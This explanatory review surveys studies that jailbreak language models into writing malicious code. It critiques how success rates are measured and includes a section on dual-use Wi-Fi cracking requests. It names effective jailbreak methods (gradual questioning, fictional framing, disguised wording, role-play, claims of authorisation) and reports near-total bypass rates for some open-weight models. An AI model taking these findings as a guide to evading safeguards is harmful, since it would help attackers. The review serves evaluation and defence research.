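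None of the thirteen gives Fleiss' kappa or a similar agreement statistic for its refusal labels. Some rely only on the authors' labels, and others on classifiers or automatic checks. The missing statistic matters less where the result doesn't depend on someone's judgement of an answer. RedCode, for example, runs code and uses fixed rules to check what happened, so the main concern is whether the rules detect the right thing. Young and Moody write that no corpus provides a human baseline for calibrating model judges, which seems inconsistent with their own account of MalwareBench's 300 expert labels.

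Young and Moody decline to average the thirteen sets of results, which they say would be "uninterpretable" because the prompts and judges differ too much. An 80 percent refusal rate on MalwareBench means something different from the same rate on CySecBench, since MalwareBench applies jailbreaks to handwritten requests and CySecBench consists of machine-written prompts about ten types of attack. An average would also give most weight to the kinds of test that researchers happened to publish most often. Young and Moody disclose an interest, since they recommend methods that their own prompt collection uses. But anyone can check whether a paper reports kappa, and their reason for not pooling the rates holds regardless of that interest.

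### When two rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The first, conceptual coherence, requires both rates to estimate quantities that make sense to compare. Their analogy is a medical trial that compares two-year survival on a new treatment with three-year survival on the old one. A larger sample would not fix that trial or a comparison between one try and the best of 392.

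The other condition is measurement validity, which means that each rate has to measure what the researcher says it does. The requests must represent the harm in question, and the judge must apply the intended definition of success. Using the same judge for both models does not guarantee this. If α is the true success rate, the rate that a single-try test will report on average is:

expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

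The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that the judge labels as successes, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it labels as successes. Suppose attacks on each of two models have a true success rate of 50 percent, and the judge labels 80 percent of each model's answers correctly. If the judge has a TPR of 76 percent and an FPR of 16 percent on the first model's answers, the measured ASR is 46 percent. If it has a TPR of 90 percent and an FPR of 30 percent on the second model's answers, the measured ASR is 60 percent. The second model looks considerably less safe only because the judge makes different errors on its answers.

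Something like this has happened in practice. Andriushchenko and colleagues noticed that two of their judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe responses for a harmful one, a mistake that was rare with other models. If researchers measure the judge's errors for each model against human labels, they can rearrange the formula to estimate the true rate:

α = (ASR − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR)

In the example, this gives 50 percent for both models. The estimate is unstable when the two error rates are close together, as they would be for a judge that is hardly better than guessing. It also applies only to single tries, because repeated tries compound the judge's errors.

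### What a report should state

Drawing on the recommendations of Nguyen and colleagues, Chouldechova and colleagues and Young and Moody, a reader needs the following to interpret a success rate for malicious code:

- The exact model and version, its system prompt and sampling settings, and any filters running around it.
- Where the requests came from, how the researchers chose them, how many ask for a program and how many for an explanation. If some are versions of the same request, the number of originals matters too.
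- The number of tries and turns allowed for each request, and when the tester stopped. The plain requests should have had the same number of tries.
- The definition of success, including any score threshold, and whether the rate counts answers or requests.
- Who or what judged the answers, with the version and instructions of any model judge. Its error rates against human labels should be given separately for each model and type of attack, along with whether the same judge helped to guide the attack.
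- The number of successes and the number of cases, with a confidence interval and the variation between complete repeats of the test.

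## Why is a request to crack Wi-Fi encryption hard to filter?

A request for help cracking Wi-Fi encryption is dual-use, meaning that the answer could serve either lawful security work or crime. A chatbot usually can't tell which the user intends, because a security audit and a break-in involve the same tools and vocabulary. The difference is whether the network's owner has agreed, and a typed request can't prove that.

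### What the request asks for

Anyone within range of a Wi-Fi network can pick up its radio signals, so the network uses secret keys to scramble its traffic. On most home networks, the keys depend on a password the whole household shares. The earliest Wi-Fi standard, WEP, was so weakly designed that outsiders could work out the key whatever the password was. With WPA2, a later standard, much of the security depends on how hard the password is to guess. WPA3, the newest, makes guessing harder, but many networks still accept WPA2 so that older devices can connect.

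Organisations often hire penetration testers to look for these weaknesses. The testers try to get into a system with its owner's permission and then report what they find. *WiFiPenTester* (Al-Sinani and Mitchell, 2026) calls wireless testing a critical part of an organisation's security checks, because many networks still have weak or reused passwords, poor settings or outdated protocols. The standard tools are public and run on ordinary hardware, and security courses teach students to use them. Someone may also want to test their own home network, which needs nobody else's permission.

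The tools are public, so refusing to explain them may do little to stop an intruder who is willing to search for instructions. However, Al-Sinani and Mitchell also describe wireless testing as slow work that requires skilled judgement, such as deciding which network to test and whether an attempt is likely to succeed. A chatbot could supply some of that judgement to a beginner, so refusals may still prevent some harm, though probably less than refusing to write new malware.

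### Permission is outside the prompt

Computer crime laws generally depend on authorisation. The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990, for example, makes unauthorised access to a computer an offence. An auditor with a signed contract and an intruder could type the same request, but only the intruder would break the law by acting on the answer.

Suppose that 1,000 people send a chatbot the same request to crack Wi-Fi encryption, and 50 of them are intruders. A filter that sees only the text must treat all 1,000 the same. Refusing stops the 50 intruders but also turns away 950 lawful users, while allowing the request helps both groups. More training can't improve on this choice, because identical requests contain nothing to distinguish the two groups. Providers also don't know how many of the requests come from intruders, so they can't easily work out which choice does less harm.

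Context can help if the user is honest. A user who says the network belongs to a neighbour gives the filter a good reason to refuse, but a claim that the work is an authorised audit is much weaker evidence, because an intruder can say the same. Young and Moody explain that the ASTRA prompt corpus, a set of 1,995 malicious requests, includes some presented as penetration tests, compliance audits or security research. Each comes with a note explaining its harmful intent, which a filter in a real product would never receive.

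A provider can check the user instead of the request, for example by offering verified access to professionals.

### A governed use of a language model

Al-Sinani and Mitchell built WiFiPenTester, an experimental system that uses a language model in authorised wireless tests. The model reads a structured summary of the networks in range and ranks them by suitability for testing, with reasons and confidence scores. The model cannot control the radio. A human tester chooses the network and must approve every active step, which conventional software then carries out. The tester also sees and approves each prompt before the system sends it to the model.

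The system records prompts, answers and actions so others can review them. It leaves recovered passwords and raw network traffic out of the prompts, and it can use a model running on the tester's own computer, which keeps the client's information in-house. Even an authorised test can disrupt other people's devices, because neighbouring networks share the same airwaves. Al-Sinani and Mitchell therefore treat human approval as essential and accept that their controls can't remove the tester's legal responsibility.

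The prompt tells the model that the test is authorised, sets out its limits and casts the model as an experienced tester. An intruder could use the same prompt. A filter that flags role-play and claims of authority might reasonably block it, but Al-Sinani and Mitchell met no refusals in their experiments with OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. If a model did refuse, they suggest switching to another, which an intruder could also do. The owner's permission makes this use lawful and the human tester keeps it within bounds, so neither depends on the model's safety training.

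Al-Sinani and Mitchell report that the model improved the choice of networks and made the tests more efficient. They describe these gains only qualitatively and leave a quantitative comparison with existing tools to future work. They also found that small changes in the order or phrasing of the data sometimes changed the rankings. Their work is reasonable evidence that governed use is practical, but it does little to show how much a lawful tester loses when a chatbot refuses.

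### A Wi-Fi request in a French student's study

One of the few published results for a Wi-Fi request comes from *Evaluation empirique de la sécurisation et de l'alignement de ChatGPT et Gemini* (Nouailles, 2025), by a master's student at the University of Poitiers. Nouailles compared the two chatbots in January and early February 2025 and published the results that June.

Nouailles assembled 40 jailbreak instructions, some of them several messages long, with ten in each of four families:

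- role-play
- "admin mode", which tells the chatbot to act as a character without rules
- the "choice attack", a gradual series of questions in neutral language
- language switching, which mixes languages or encodes part of the request.

He tried each instruction up to ten times on each chatbot, resetting the chatbot between tries. The study's totals of 80 instructions and 800 attempts combine both chatbots, so the denominators for each chatbot are 40 instructions and 400 attempts.

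Nouailles tried each instruction ten times and counted it as a successful jailbreak if at least five attempts worked. He also recorded whether each instruction had produced any malicious content, and reports totals of 15 for ChatGPT and 21 for Gemini. His table gives no denominator, but the totals must count instructions rather than attempts, because two ChatGPT instructions alone worked 18 times. Out of 40 instructions, the rates are therefore 37.5 percent for ChatGPT and 52.5 percent for Gemini.

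These are not success rates under the five-in-ten rule. One Gemini instruction worked once in ten tries, and Nouailles recorded it as a failed jailbreak that still produced malicious content.

The gradual questions worked best on both chatbots, and only one of the ten failed on Gemini. ChatGPT largely resisted the other three families of instructions. Role-play and admin mode worked better on Gemini, while language switching produced two jailbreaks on Gemini and none on ChatGPT.

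The Wi-Fi request, one of those two, asked for help exploiting weaknesses in a wireless network and disguised some of the words. It worked on seven of ten tries with Gemini and none of ten with ChatGPT. Nouailles suggests that ChatGPT either failed to interpret requests of this kind or translated them before checking them. Only the second explanation would mean that a filter recognised the danger. He didn't try the same request in plain words, so it is unclear whether Gemini would have answered without the disguise.

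Another of his results suggests that wording mattered more than subject. A series of neutral questions about password cracking worked on all ten tries with ChatGPT, while the Wi-Fi request never worked, even though cracking a Wi-Fi network often means guessing its password. The password questions were about well-known techniques, which a provider might be happy for its chatbot to explain. Marking the answers as malicious means assuming that the person had no lawful reason to ask.

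Nouailles then ran the malware that the chatbots had written on virtual machines with no internet access. He ran code from 11 Gemini instructions and judged that five of them had produced malicious programs. He classed code as harmless if it had no effect or if he ran out of time to fix its errors, so a tester with more time might have counted more than five. He didn't test the answers to the Wi-Fi request, which he had classified as "exploitation" rather than malware. He doesn't say whether these tests affected the totals of 15 and 21.

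The study is useful mainly as a set of worked examples. Nouailles chose the instructions and judged the answers himself, with no second judge to check his consistency. He names the products but not the model versions, and the tests are now almost two years old. Seven of the 40 instructions translate or repeat others, so there are fewer than 40 independent cases. Even if all 40 were independent, sampling error would put the success rate between about 24 and 53 percent for ChatGPT and between 38 and 67 percent for Gemini. Gemini may well have been easier to jailbreak at the time, but the size of the gap is very uncertain. Nouailles also set out to test whether safeguards improve over time, which a single round of tests can't show.

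Nouailles reports that requests worded as penetration testing succeeded more often than requests worded as hacking. Scale Labs' finding about claims of authorisation suggests the opposite, but the two results may not conflict, because the studies used different requests and Nouailles did not test the same requests in both wordings.

### Where Wi-Fi fits in published tests

Researchers have no agreed category for wireless attacks. The table shows the closest match in each of five classification schemes. Only Nouailles classified an actual Wi-Fi request, and the other matches are inferred from the category names.

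| Scheme | How it divides requests | Closest match for Wi-Fi cracking |
|---|---|---|
| Nouailles | Three types of cyberattack | Exploitation |
| RMCBench | Eleven categories of malicious code | Network attacks |
| MalwareBench | Six domains based on the user's aim | Privilege access or information theft |
| MOCHA | Thirteen families of malware | None |
| Young and Moody | 22 categories merged from thirteen corpora | Network attacks |

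Network attacks are one of the best-covered categories in Young and Moody's review, appearing in at least seven of the thirteen corpora. But their examples are eavesdropping on traffic and intercepting it between two parties, so a corpus could contain hundreds of such prompts and none about recovering a Wi-Fi password.

Coverage is much thinner for the equipment itself, such as a router and its firmware (built-in software). Only two corpora, CySecBench and ASTRA, include attacks on embedded and internet-connected devices, and only these two cover hardware attacks. ASTRA has about 60 prompts on embedded and internet-connected devices, drawn from its categories for malware on mobile phones and payment terminals. CySecBench has about 400 prompts on hardware attacks, and ASTRA has about 40. Young and Moody also count about 50 firmware prompts in ASTRA, but they are inconsistent about whether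 any other corpus covers firmware.

These counts are rough. Where a corpus didn't publish a breakdown, Young and Moody assumed that its prompts were spread evenly across the categories, and did not reclassify the prompts themselves. They also point out that writing more prompts wouldn't fill every gap. An attack on firmware, for example, usually requires a copy of that device's software, so a single typed request is a poor way to test whether a model can help. Wireless attacks are similarly hard to test, because success depends on signal strength and on which devices are active. A judge could check whether a Wi-Fi answer looked plausible, but would need a test network to find out whether it worked.

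None of the thirteen corpora appears to report a separate success rate for Wi-Fi requests. A general malware rate is a poor substitute, partly because results vary widely by subject. In *LLMs Caught in the Crossfire*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2025) used MalwareBench to test 29 models, scoring each answer from 0 for a refusal to 4 for complete and harmful code. The average score was 1.82 for information theft but only 0.79 for denial-of-service attacks and for malware that downloads or spreads itself. Li and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because the models' training data covered some subjects more than others, or because some providers apply stricter rules to certain subjects. A Wi-Fi request could also be either detailed or rough, and they found that models refused 66.7 percent of detailed requests but only 47.5 percent of rough ones.

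Researchers who test models on malware ask for a new program, while someone asking about Wi-Fi may want an explanation or help with an existing tool. Models can treat these requests differently even when the subject is the same.

Deciding what counts as a success is a larger problem. The filter has clearly failed if a chatbot writes working ransomware on request, but a chatbot that explains how to test a Wi-Fi password may be giving a lawful user appropriate help. A success rate for Wi-Fi requests would therefore count legitimate help along with filter failures. It could be higher than the malware rate because so many of the requests are legitimate, or lower because words such as "crack" trigger filters.

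A better test would make the same technical request in three versions, one describing an authorised audit, one describing a break-in and one giving no context, and report refusals separately for each. The audit version would still measure only how a model responds to a claim of permission, because the model could not verify the claim.

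## What success rates have studies of malicious-code requests reported?

Published success rates for malicious-code requests vary widely. A January 2025 study reported 17 percent for one chatbot and 88 percent for another. Some of the variation between studies arises because they define success differently.

### One keylogger and 36 small models

Benjamin, Braca and colleagues (2024), in *Systematically Analyzing Prompt Injection Vulnerabilities in Diverse LLM Architectures*, asked 36 models to write a keylogger in Python. They first tried 50 prompts on various models, then wrote four more based on the successful ones. All four gave an innocent-sounding reason for the request, and one also mixed it with harmless questions. In October 2024 they ran each of these four prompts on every model, for a total of 144 tests.

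The lead author read the answers and counted a test as a success if the code could be used for keylogging or adapted for it. By this standard, 81 of the 144 tests (56 percent) succeeded. Ten models produced such code for all four prompts, and five produced it for none. Counting models instead of tests would give a rate of 86 percent, because 31 of the 36 models produced such code at least once.

These results are a poor guide to the chatbots most people were using, even in 2024. All 36 models were open-weight and had 14 billion parameters or fewer. Several were versions of the same model, including three of Llama 3 8B and three of Llama 3.1 8B. One was Llama Guard, a safety classifier that isn't meant to write programs. Benjamin and colleagues show ChatGPT refusing a plain request for a keylogger, but they report no such test on the 36 models. Some of those models might have written the keylogger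 without a pretext, so we can't tell from the 56 percent how much the pretexts helped.

Benjamin and colleagues also conclude that a model's size strongly influences its vulnerability, but their evidence is weak. One of their statistical models predicted with 86 percent accuracy whether a language model would fail at least once. Since 86 percent of the language models did, predicting failure every time would have been just as accurate. They also list OpenChat 3.5 as having 3.5 billion parameters, but 3.5 is its version number, and it has about seven billion parameters.

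### How far do jailbreaks lower refusal rates?

MalwareBench, which Li and colleagues published in June 2025, pairs 320 plain requests, in 29 categories of malicious function, with eleven jailbreak versions of each request. According to the paper's abstract, models refused an average of 60.93 percent of the plain requests and 39.92 percent of the jailbreak prompts. Young and Moody repeat both figures in their review and round them to 61 and 40 percent in the paper on their prompt bank.

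The 39.92 percent doesn't match the rest of the paper. Li and colleagues report refusal rates under jailbreaks of 51.50 percent for coding models and 41.47 percent for general ones, so an average of the two groups couldn't be as low as 39.92 percent. Their full results for all 29 models average 49.65 percent.

The published results for plain requests cover only twelve of the 29 models, which refused 61.12 percent on average. The same twelve models refused an average of about 53.5 percent of jailbreak requests. The jailbreaks therefore lowered these models' refusal rate by less than 8 percentage points, while the abstract implies a fall of 21.

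Even the smaller fall depends on which model judges the answers. The 53.5 percent refusal rate for jailbreak prompts is an average of three language models' verdicts. The twelve models refused about 49 percent of these prompts according to GPT-4o, but about 64 percent according to GPT-4o-mini, which is higher than their refusal rate for plain requests. Li and colleagues don't say which judge scored the plain requests, so the true effect could be a fall of about 12 points or no fall at all.

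An average over eleven methods also understates what a determined user would achieve, because such a user would drop the methods that fail. Across the 29 models, the refusal rate was 31.92 percent when the jailbreak replaced alarming words with harmless ones and 72.97 percent when it put the request into a cipher.

Li and colleagues also state that most models gave fully malicious code, scored 4 out of 4, for more than half of the requests. This can't mean more than half of all answers, because a model that scored 4 on half its answers would average at least 2, and only seven of the 29 models did. The statement could be true if they counted a request whenever at least one of its eleven versions produced fully malicious code, but they don't explain how they counted.

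### Why the remainder is not the rate of harmful code

A refusal rate of 49.65 percent means that models gave some other answer to the remaining 50.35 percent of the jailbreak prompts. Li and colleagues describe these answers as containing malicious content, but this contradicts their own scoring scale. A refusal scores 0, an incoherent or irrelevant answer scores 1, an idea without code scores 2, brief and flawed code scores 3, and complete malicious code scores 4.

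The averages put limits on how many answers could have earned a 4. The largest possible share occurs if every other answer was irrelevant, and the smallest if every other answer scored 3:

largest share scoring 4 = (average score − share answered) ÷ 3

smallest share scoring 4 = average score − 3 × share answered

The average score across all the models was 1.45, so at most about 32 percent of the prompts could have produced complete malicious code. The models failed to refuse a larger share of the prompts, about 50 percent.

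The gap is largest for weak models. CodeGen-Multi, a coding model with only 350 million parameters, answered 45 percent of the prompts but had an average score of 0.57, so no more than about 4 percent of the prompts could have scored 4. DeepSeek-R1, a much more capable model, answered 66 percent and averaged 2.45, so between 46 and 60 percent scored 4. DeepSeek-R1 was therefore at least ten times as likely to supply the complete program, and the refusal rates understate how much less safe it is than CodeGen-Multi. A score of 4 doesn't prove that the program runs, because the judges only read the code.

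### Rates for commercial chatbots

In *CySecBench*, Wahréus, Hussain and Papadimitratos (2025) tested ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude through their developer APIs, using their own method to disguise the requests. GPT-4o-mini scored each answer from 1 to 5. Only a 5 counted as a success, and answers to cybersecurity requests had to include code to get one. The success rates were 17.4 percent for Claude, 65.4 percent for ChatGPT and 88.4 percent for Gemini.

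Wahréus and colleagues don't name the versions they tested, and they give two different totals for the number of requests. In the text they describe 1,000 requests, 100 from each of ten categories, but the caption to their results gives 50 per category, or 500 in all. Five hundred seems slightly more likely, because all three percentages correspond to a whole number of successes out of 500. If there were 1,000 requests, that would happen by chance about one time in eight.

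The requests are also mixed. Wahréus and colleagues read a random sample of 500 from the full collection and found that 29 weren't malicious or made no sense. Most of their published examples ask how to carry out an attack, and the disguise turned these questions into requests for code. Young and Moody therefore filtered the collection for instructions to write code before using it in their prompt bank.

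When Wahréus and colleagues used a similar disguise on AdvBench, whose requests cover many kinds of harm, the success rates fell to 0.96 percent for Claude, 50.0 percent for Gemini and 52.5 percent for ChatGPT. Gemini's rate had been much higher than ChatGPT's on the cybersecurity requests, but the two were about level on AdvBench. The AdvBench test didn't always require code, so the change of subject may not fully explain the different results. Neither test included the undisguised requests for comparison.

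Unit 42's *Investigating LLM Jailbreaking of Popular Generative AI Web Products* reports November 2024 results for 17 chatbots tested through their websites. Most people use chatbots this way, and providers may have added filters there that developers don't get. Testers entered the prompts by hand and checked the answers themselves, counting either code or instructions for making malicious software as a success. They succeeded in 28.3 percent of 2,550 single-turn attempts and 54.6 percent of 850 multi-turn attempts.

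Multi-turn methods succeeded almost twice as often as single-turn methods in Unit 42's test, but the comparison is uneven. Unit 42 chose two multi-turn methods because they were the most effective it had observed, and compared them with six single-turn methods of very mixed quality, a bias it acknowledges. One of the six is mainly meant to extract a model's training data and never produced malware. Without it, the single-turn rate would be about 34 percent. Fictional framing, the best single-turn method, succeeded in 73.9 percent of malware attempts, while the two multi-turn methods succeeded in 52.5 and 56.7 percent. The test is also smaller than the number of attempts suggests, because the testers wrote only five prompts for each method and repeated each one five times.

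Unit 42 belongs to Palo Alto Networks, which sells security products and so benefits if customers think chatbots are risky. The article also promotes those products. Unit 42 doesn't name the chatbots it tested, so nobody else can repeat the tests on them. It does explain how it calculated the rates, which makes the uneven comparison easy to spot.

*Red Teaming the Mind of the Machine* (Pathade, 2025) reports a 58.3 percent success rate for malicious code. Pathade, an independent researcher, collected more than 1,400 jailbreak prompts from public repositories, forums and earlier studies, and tried them on GPT-4, Claude 2, Mistral 7B and Vicuna-13B. The paper doesn't give the number of prompts that asked for malicious code, and seven successes in only twelve tries would produce the same rate.

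Pathade doesn't break the result down by model either, remarking only that malicious code was especially easy to get from Vicuna and Mistral. Across all subjects, those two had the lowest success rates, at 69.4 and 71.3 percent, compared with 87.2 percent for GPT-4. The pattern for malicious code therefore seems to be reversed, but Pathade doesn't explain why. The scoring combined a search for trigger words, a GPT model's assessment and a measure of how much the answer differed from a typical refusal, but the paper doesn't explain how it combined them. Neither the word search nor the refusal measure can distinguish a working program from irrelevant text, so the 58.3 percent is best treated as a rough rate of non-refusal.

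Researchers who propose a new attack choose its targets and settings, so the success rates they report are likely to be high. *Prompt, Divide, and Conquer* (Wahréus, Hussain and Papadimitratos, 2025) reports a success rate of 73.2 percent on 500 prompts when measured by the vote of three model judges, and 93.8 percent when measured by a single judge.

### The results side by side

Young and Moody summarise three other tests from 2025 that measure something different. MOCHA tests multi-turn conversations but also includes single-turn prompts. CIRCLE asks chatbots that can run code to use up memory, processing power or disk space, which would mainly harm the provider's computers.

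Scam2Prompt uses ordinary programming requests that lead models to include links to scam websites. This isn't user-level prompt injection, because the user hasn't asked for anything malicious and is a potential victim. The test includes only the 1,559 prompts that worked on all four models used to build it. The success rate for those four is therefore 100 percent by design, and the rates for seven other models are more informative.

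| Study | Date | Models | Requests | Judge | What the rate counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benjamin and colleagues | Oct 2024 | 36 small open-weight models | 4 prompts for a keylogger | Lead author | Tests that gave usable or adaptable code | 56% |
| Unit 42, single-turn | Nov 2024 | 17 consumer products | 30 prompts, repeated | Human testers | Attempts that gave code or instructions | 28.3% |
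| Unit 42, multi-turn | Nov 2024 | The same 17 products | 10 prompts, repeated | Human testers | Attempts that gave code or instructions | 54.6% |
| Wahréus and colleagues, CySecBench | Jan 2025 | Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini | 500 or 1,000 | GPT-4o-mini | Requests with a top-rated answer | 17.4%, 65.4%, 88.4% |
| Pathade | May 2025 | 4 models | Not stated for code | Keywords, GPT model, text similarity | Probably answers that weren't refusals | 58.3% |
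| Li and colleagues, MalwareBench | June 2025 | 29 models | 3,520 | Three models, averaged | Refusals | 49.65% |
| MOCHA | 2025 | 20 models | Single-turn and multi-turn sets | Automated | Refusals, as averages | 13.0–54.5% for closed models, 2.5–49.0% for open ones |
| CIRCLE | 2025 | 7 commercial models | 1,260 | Automated check of what ran | Refusals | 7.1% for o4-mini, 0.5% for GPT-4.1 |
| Scam2Prompt | 2025 | 7 models not used to build it | 1,559 | Databases of malicious links | Answers containing a scam link | 12.7–43.8% |

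Newer models have replaced every model in the table. Benjamin and colleagues tested members of the Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral 7B and Qwen 1.5 families. Pathade's models were already old in May 2025, especially Claude 2, which Anthropic had replaced several times. Li and colleagues tested models that were more recent at the time, including GPT-4o, o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. The unnamed versions behind the CySecBench and Unit 42 results are also obsolete, as are the models in the three tests that Young and Moody summarise, such as Gemini 1.5 in MOCHA, o4-mini in CIRCLE and the 2025 models in Scam2Prompt. People can still download the older open-weight models, so those results may describe models a user could run today.

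### Differences between models and between tests

Some of the differences do come from the models. MalwareBench used the same prompts and judges for every model, and refusal rates ranged from 20.5 percent for WizardCoder to 77.3 percent for o1-preview. The gap between Claude and Gemini in CySecBench is also far too large to be sampling error, and it fits with Nouailles's finding that Gemini was easier to jailbreak than ChatGPT.

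Model size explains little of this variation. In MalwareBench, the 70-billion-parameter version of CodeLlama refused 77 percent of requests and the 7-billion-parameter version refused 48 percent, but the larger version of Qwen2.5-Coder refused less often than the smaller one, at 38 percent compared with 50 percent.

The ranking of two models can also depend on the jailbreak. Claude was much safer than ChatGPT in CySecBench, but in MalwareBench GPT-4o refused 65 percent of the prompts and Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 61 percent. When one jailbreak disguised the wording of the prompts, GPT-4o refused 99 percent and Claude only 18 percent. When the prompts were in languages with little training data, Claude refused 71 percent and GPT-4o 54 percent.

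Apparent differences between models may also come from the filters around them. Li and colleagues tested another version of GPT-4o, which they label "nosafe" without explaining the term. It refused 44 percent of the prompts with disguised wording, compared with 99 percent for the ordinary version. If the label means the outside filters were off, those filters did most of the blocking.

The reported refusal rate can depend as much on the model judging the answers as on the model being tested. GPT-4o classified 49.6 percent of WizardCoder 33B's answers as refusals, while Llama 3.3 classified 13.7 percent of the same answers as refusals. Across all 29 models tested, the average refusal rate was 40.7 percent with Llama 3.3 as the judge and 63.2 percent with GPT-4o-mini.

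The form of the task similarly affects refusal rates. In RMCBench, models refused 40.36 percent of requests for new code but only 11.52 percent of requests to work on existing code, so the benchmark's overall rate depends heavily on its mix of the two. In MOCHA, splitting the task across a conversation lowered one coding model's refusal rate by 54 percentage points.

Studies also disagree on whether malicious code is easier to obtain than other forbidden material. It had the lowest success rate of the four subjects Pathade reports, well below the 85.5 percent for political content. Unit 42 found that malware was the easiest to obtain of five kinds of harmful content, in both single-turn and multi-turn tests. Unit 42's comparison is probably more reliable, because it applied the same methods to every subject, while Pathade took different prompts for each subject from public collections.

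## How do current closed and open-weight models compare?

The best-protected closed models resist requests for help with cyberattacks far better than the open-weight models tested alongside them. But some closed models are easy to jailbreak, and open-weight models vary widely. Several of the best-known tests combine cyber requests with chemical and biological ones, so their headline rates may not apply to malicious code.

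### Testing what an attacker would meet

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a Safety Index on 1 December. The company, which benchmarks AI models, tests closed models through their makers' services and runs open-weight models on local machines without safety classifiers. This sensibly represents an attacker's options, but it can't separate the effect of a closed model's refusal training from the effect of the classifiers around it.

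The index covers 56 models and combines five evaluations. Four are versions of public tests: FORTRESS-AA, CyberSecEval-AA, Iris Safety-AA and OR-Bench-AA. The fifth, AA-Safety-Adversarial, is the company's own test of whether models still refuse when common jailbreak techniques are used.

A model that refused everything would get a perfect refusal rate, so the index also gives credit for answering harmless requests about the same subjects. The score is a weighted mean of the two rates, with more weight on refusals. Suppose model A refuses 95 percent of harmful requests and answers 60 percent of harmless ones, while model B refuses 80 percent and answers 95 percent. If refusals count twice as much as answers, B scores higher, 85 to 83.3. If they count three times as much, A scores higher, 86.3 to 83.8. A high score therefore doesn't necessarily mean a low attack success rate.

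Artificial Analysis limited the first version of its index to harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use, so a dual-use request, such as the one about Wi-Fi encryption, falls outside it. The index covers offensive cyber requests along with subjects such as self-harm and child safety, so a reader interested in malware needs the cyber results rather than the overall score.

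### Three results for one open-weight model

Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in October 2026, shows how much the form of a request can matter. Researchers at FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests AI safeguards, asked the model directly for help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks, and it complied with 0.3 percent of the requests (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026, *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*).

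The model complied more often in a test by Arena, which is best known for ranking chatbots by users' votes. Arena took 735 dangerous requests from 180,000 real conversations and gave them to 15 open-weight models working as agents, with tools but no internet access. Each model tried each request five times, and other models judged whether it had helped. Kimi K3.1 Pro complied in 8.4 percent of runs, according to 凤凰网's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results. The models averaged about 15 percent, ranging from 3.6 percent for Inkling 2 Small, by the American company Thinking Machines, to 44.2 percent for MiniMax M3.1 Flash.

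Arena's requests covered cyberattacks, scams and invasions of privacy. Models complied in 11.6 percent of the cyberattack runs and 18.9 percent of the scam runs, so the overall average overstates how often they helped with cyberattacks.

Arena also found that models complied in 26.9 percent of runs that began with a tool call, compared with 2.1 percent of runs that began with a written reply. Models that start with a tool call may already be likely to comply, so making them write first wouldn't necessarily help. In 29.5 percent of cases, a model refused only after taking an action. A judge that read only the final message could count those cases as safe, although the action may not have done any harm.

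The third result comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the model refused none of AISI's cyber tasks, which set agents to attack simulated networks. A likely reason is that these tasks present an attack as a technical job, while FAR.AI's direct requests were plainly harmful. All three figures are correct, but the 0.3 percent figure alone gives a badly misleading picture of the model.

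How readily a model complies with malicious requests is separate from how capable it is. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot deliberately reduced the offensive cyber abilities of its new Kimi model before release. UK AISI nevertheless found that it matched Claude Mythos 5, a closed Anthropic model from June 2026, on three new test networks, so any reduction evidently left the model with considerable ability.

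### What happens under attack

Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine used a jailbreak to raise Kimi K3.1 Pro's compliance with harmful requests from 0.3 percent to as much as 99.4 percent. They found harmful compliance in every subject they tested, including cybersecurity, but the 99.4 percent maximum is not a rate for cybersecurity requests.

*Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026), an earlier FAR.AI study, gives a clearer result for cyber. It tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, in May. The model refused every direct request, but attacks succeeded 98 to 100 percent of the time in every subject, including cyber. The attacks took an estimated 15 minutes to two and a half hours to prepare.

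The jailbroken model also kept nearly all its normal ability in biology, chemistry and coding, so the drop in quality that Souly and colleagues found in 2024 is no longer a reliable protection.

Struppek and colleagues ran all their tests on DeepSeek's official service, so the failures weren't simply the result of running a downloaded model without added protection. DeepSeek could still add protection to its service, but it can't repair copies of the model that people have already downloaded.

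### Government tests of Chinese models

Outside tests are especially important for Chinese models because their developers publish few safety results. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) describes a review of 857 releases by nine companies between 2021 and September 2026. The research firm SemiAnalysis found published safety results for only 31 of them, and only nine had them by launch day. The companies may have run other tests privately.

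The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, tests AI models for the US government. Its latest assessment of a Chinese model, published on 17 September 2026, covers GLM-5.3, which NIST says Z.ai released on 14 August. CAISI rated GLM-5.3 the open-weight model with the strongest cyber capabilities.

Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) tested GLM-5.3's safeguards in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. Simple techniques got past them between 64 and 100 percent of the time, while the same attacks never succeeded against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic has an interest in this result because it competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai. Still, the gap is too wide to dismiss for that reason, and it is consistent with FAR.AI's findings on other open-weight models.

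The Reuters reporters Baptista and Chen quote a quite different account from Z.ai, which says it has several layers of safeguards that screen risky requests, monitor the model's work and train it to reject malicious tasks. Critics told them that such safeguards are harder to enforce once people can download and alter the model. Both accounts could be accurate if the screening and monitoring run mainly in Z.ai's own service.

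In July, CAISI and UK AISI jointly tested Kimi K3, the predecessor of Kimi K3.1 Pro. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards didn't stop it from trying to develop exploits (programs that use a software flaw) or carry out offensive operations. It was much less capable than the leading American models. In 41 exploit tasks, it never managed to run code of its choice on the target, the most serious outcome, while the leading models did so in an average of 20. Kimi K3 completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts.

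Those American scores overstate the help an ordinary customer could expect from the closed models, because the testers turned off the safeguards to measure what the models could do at their best.

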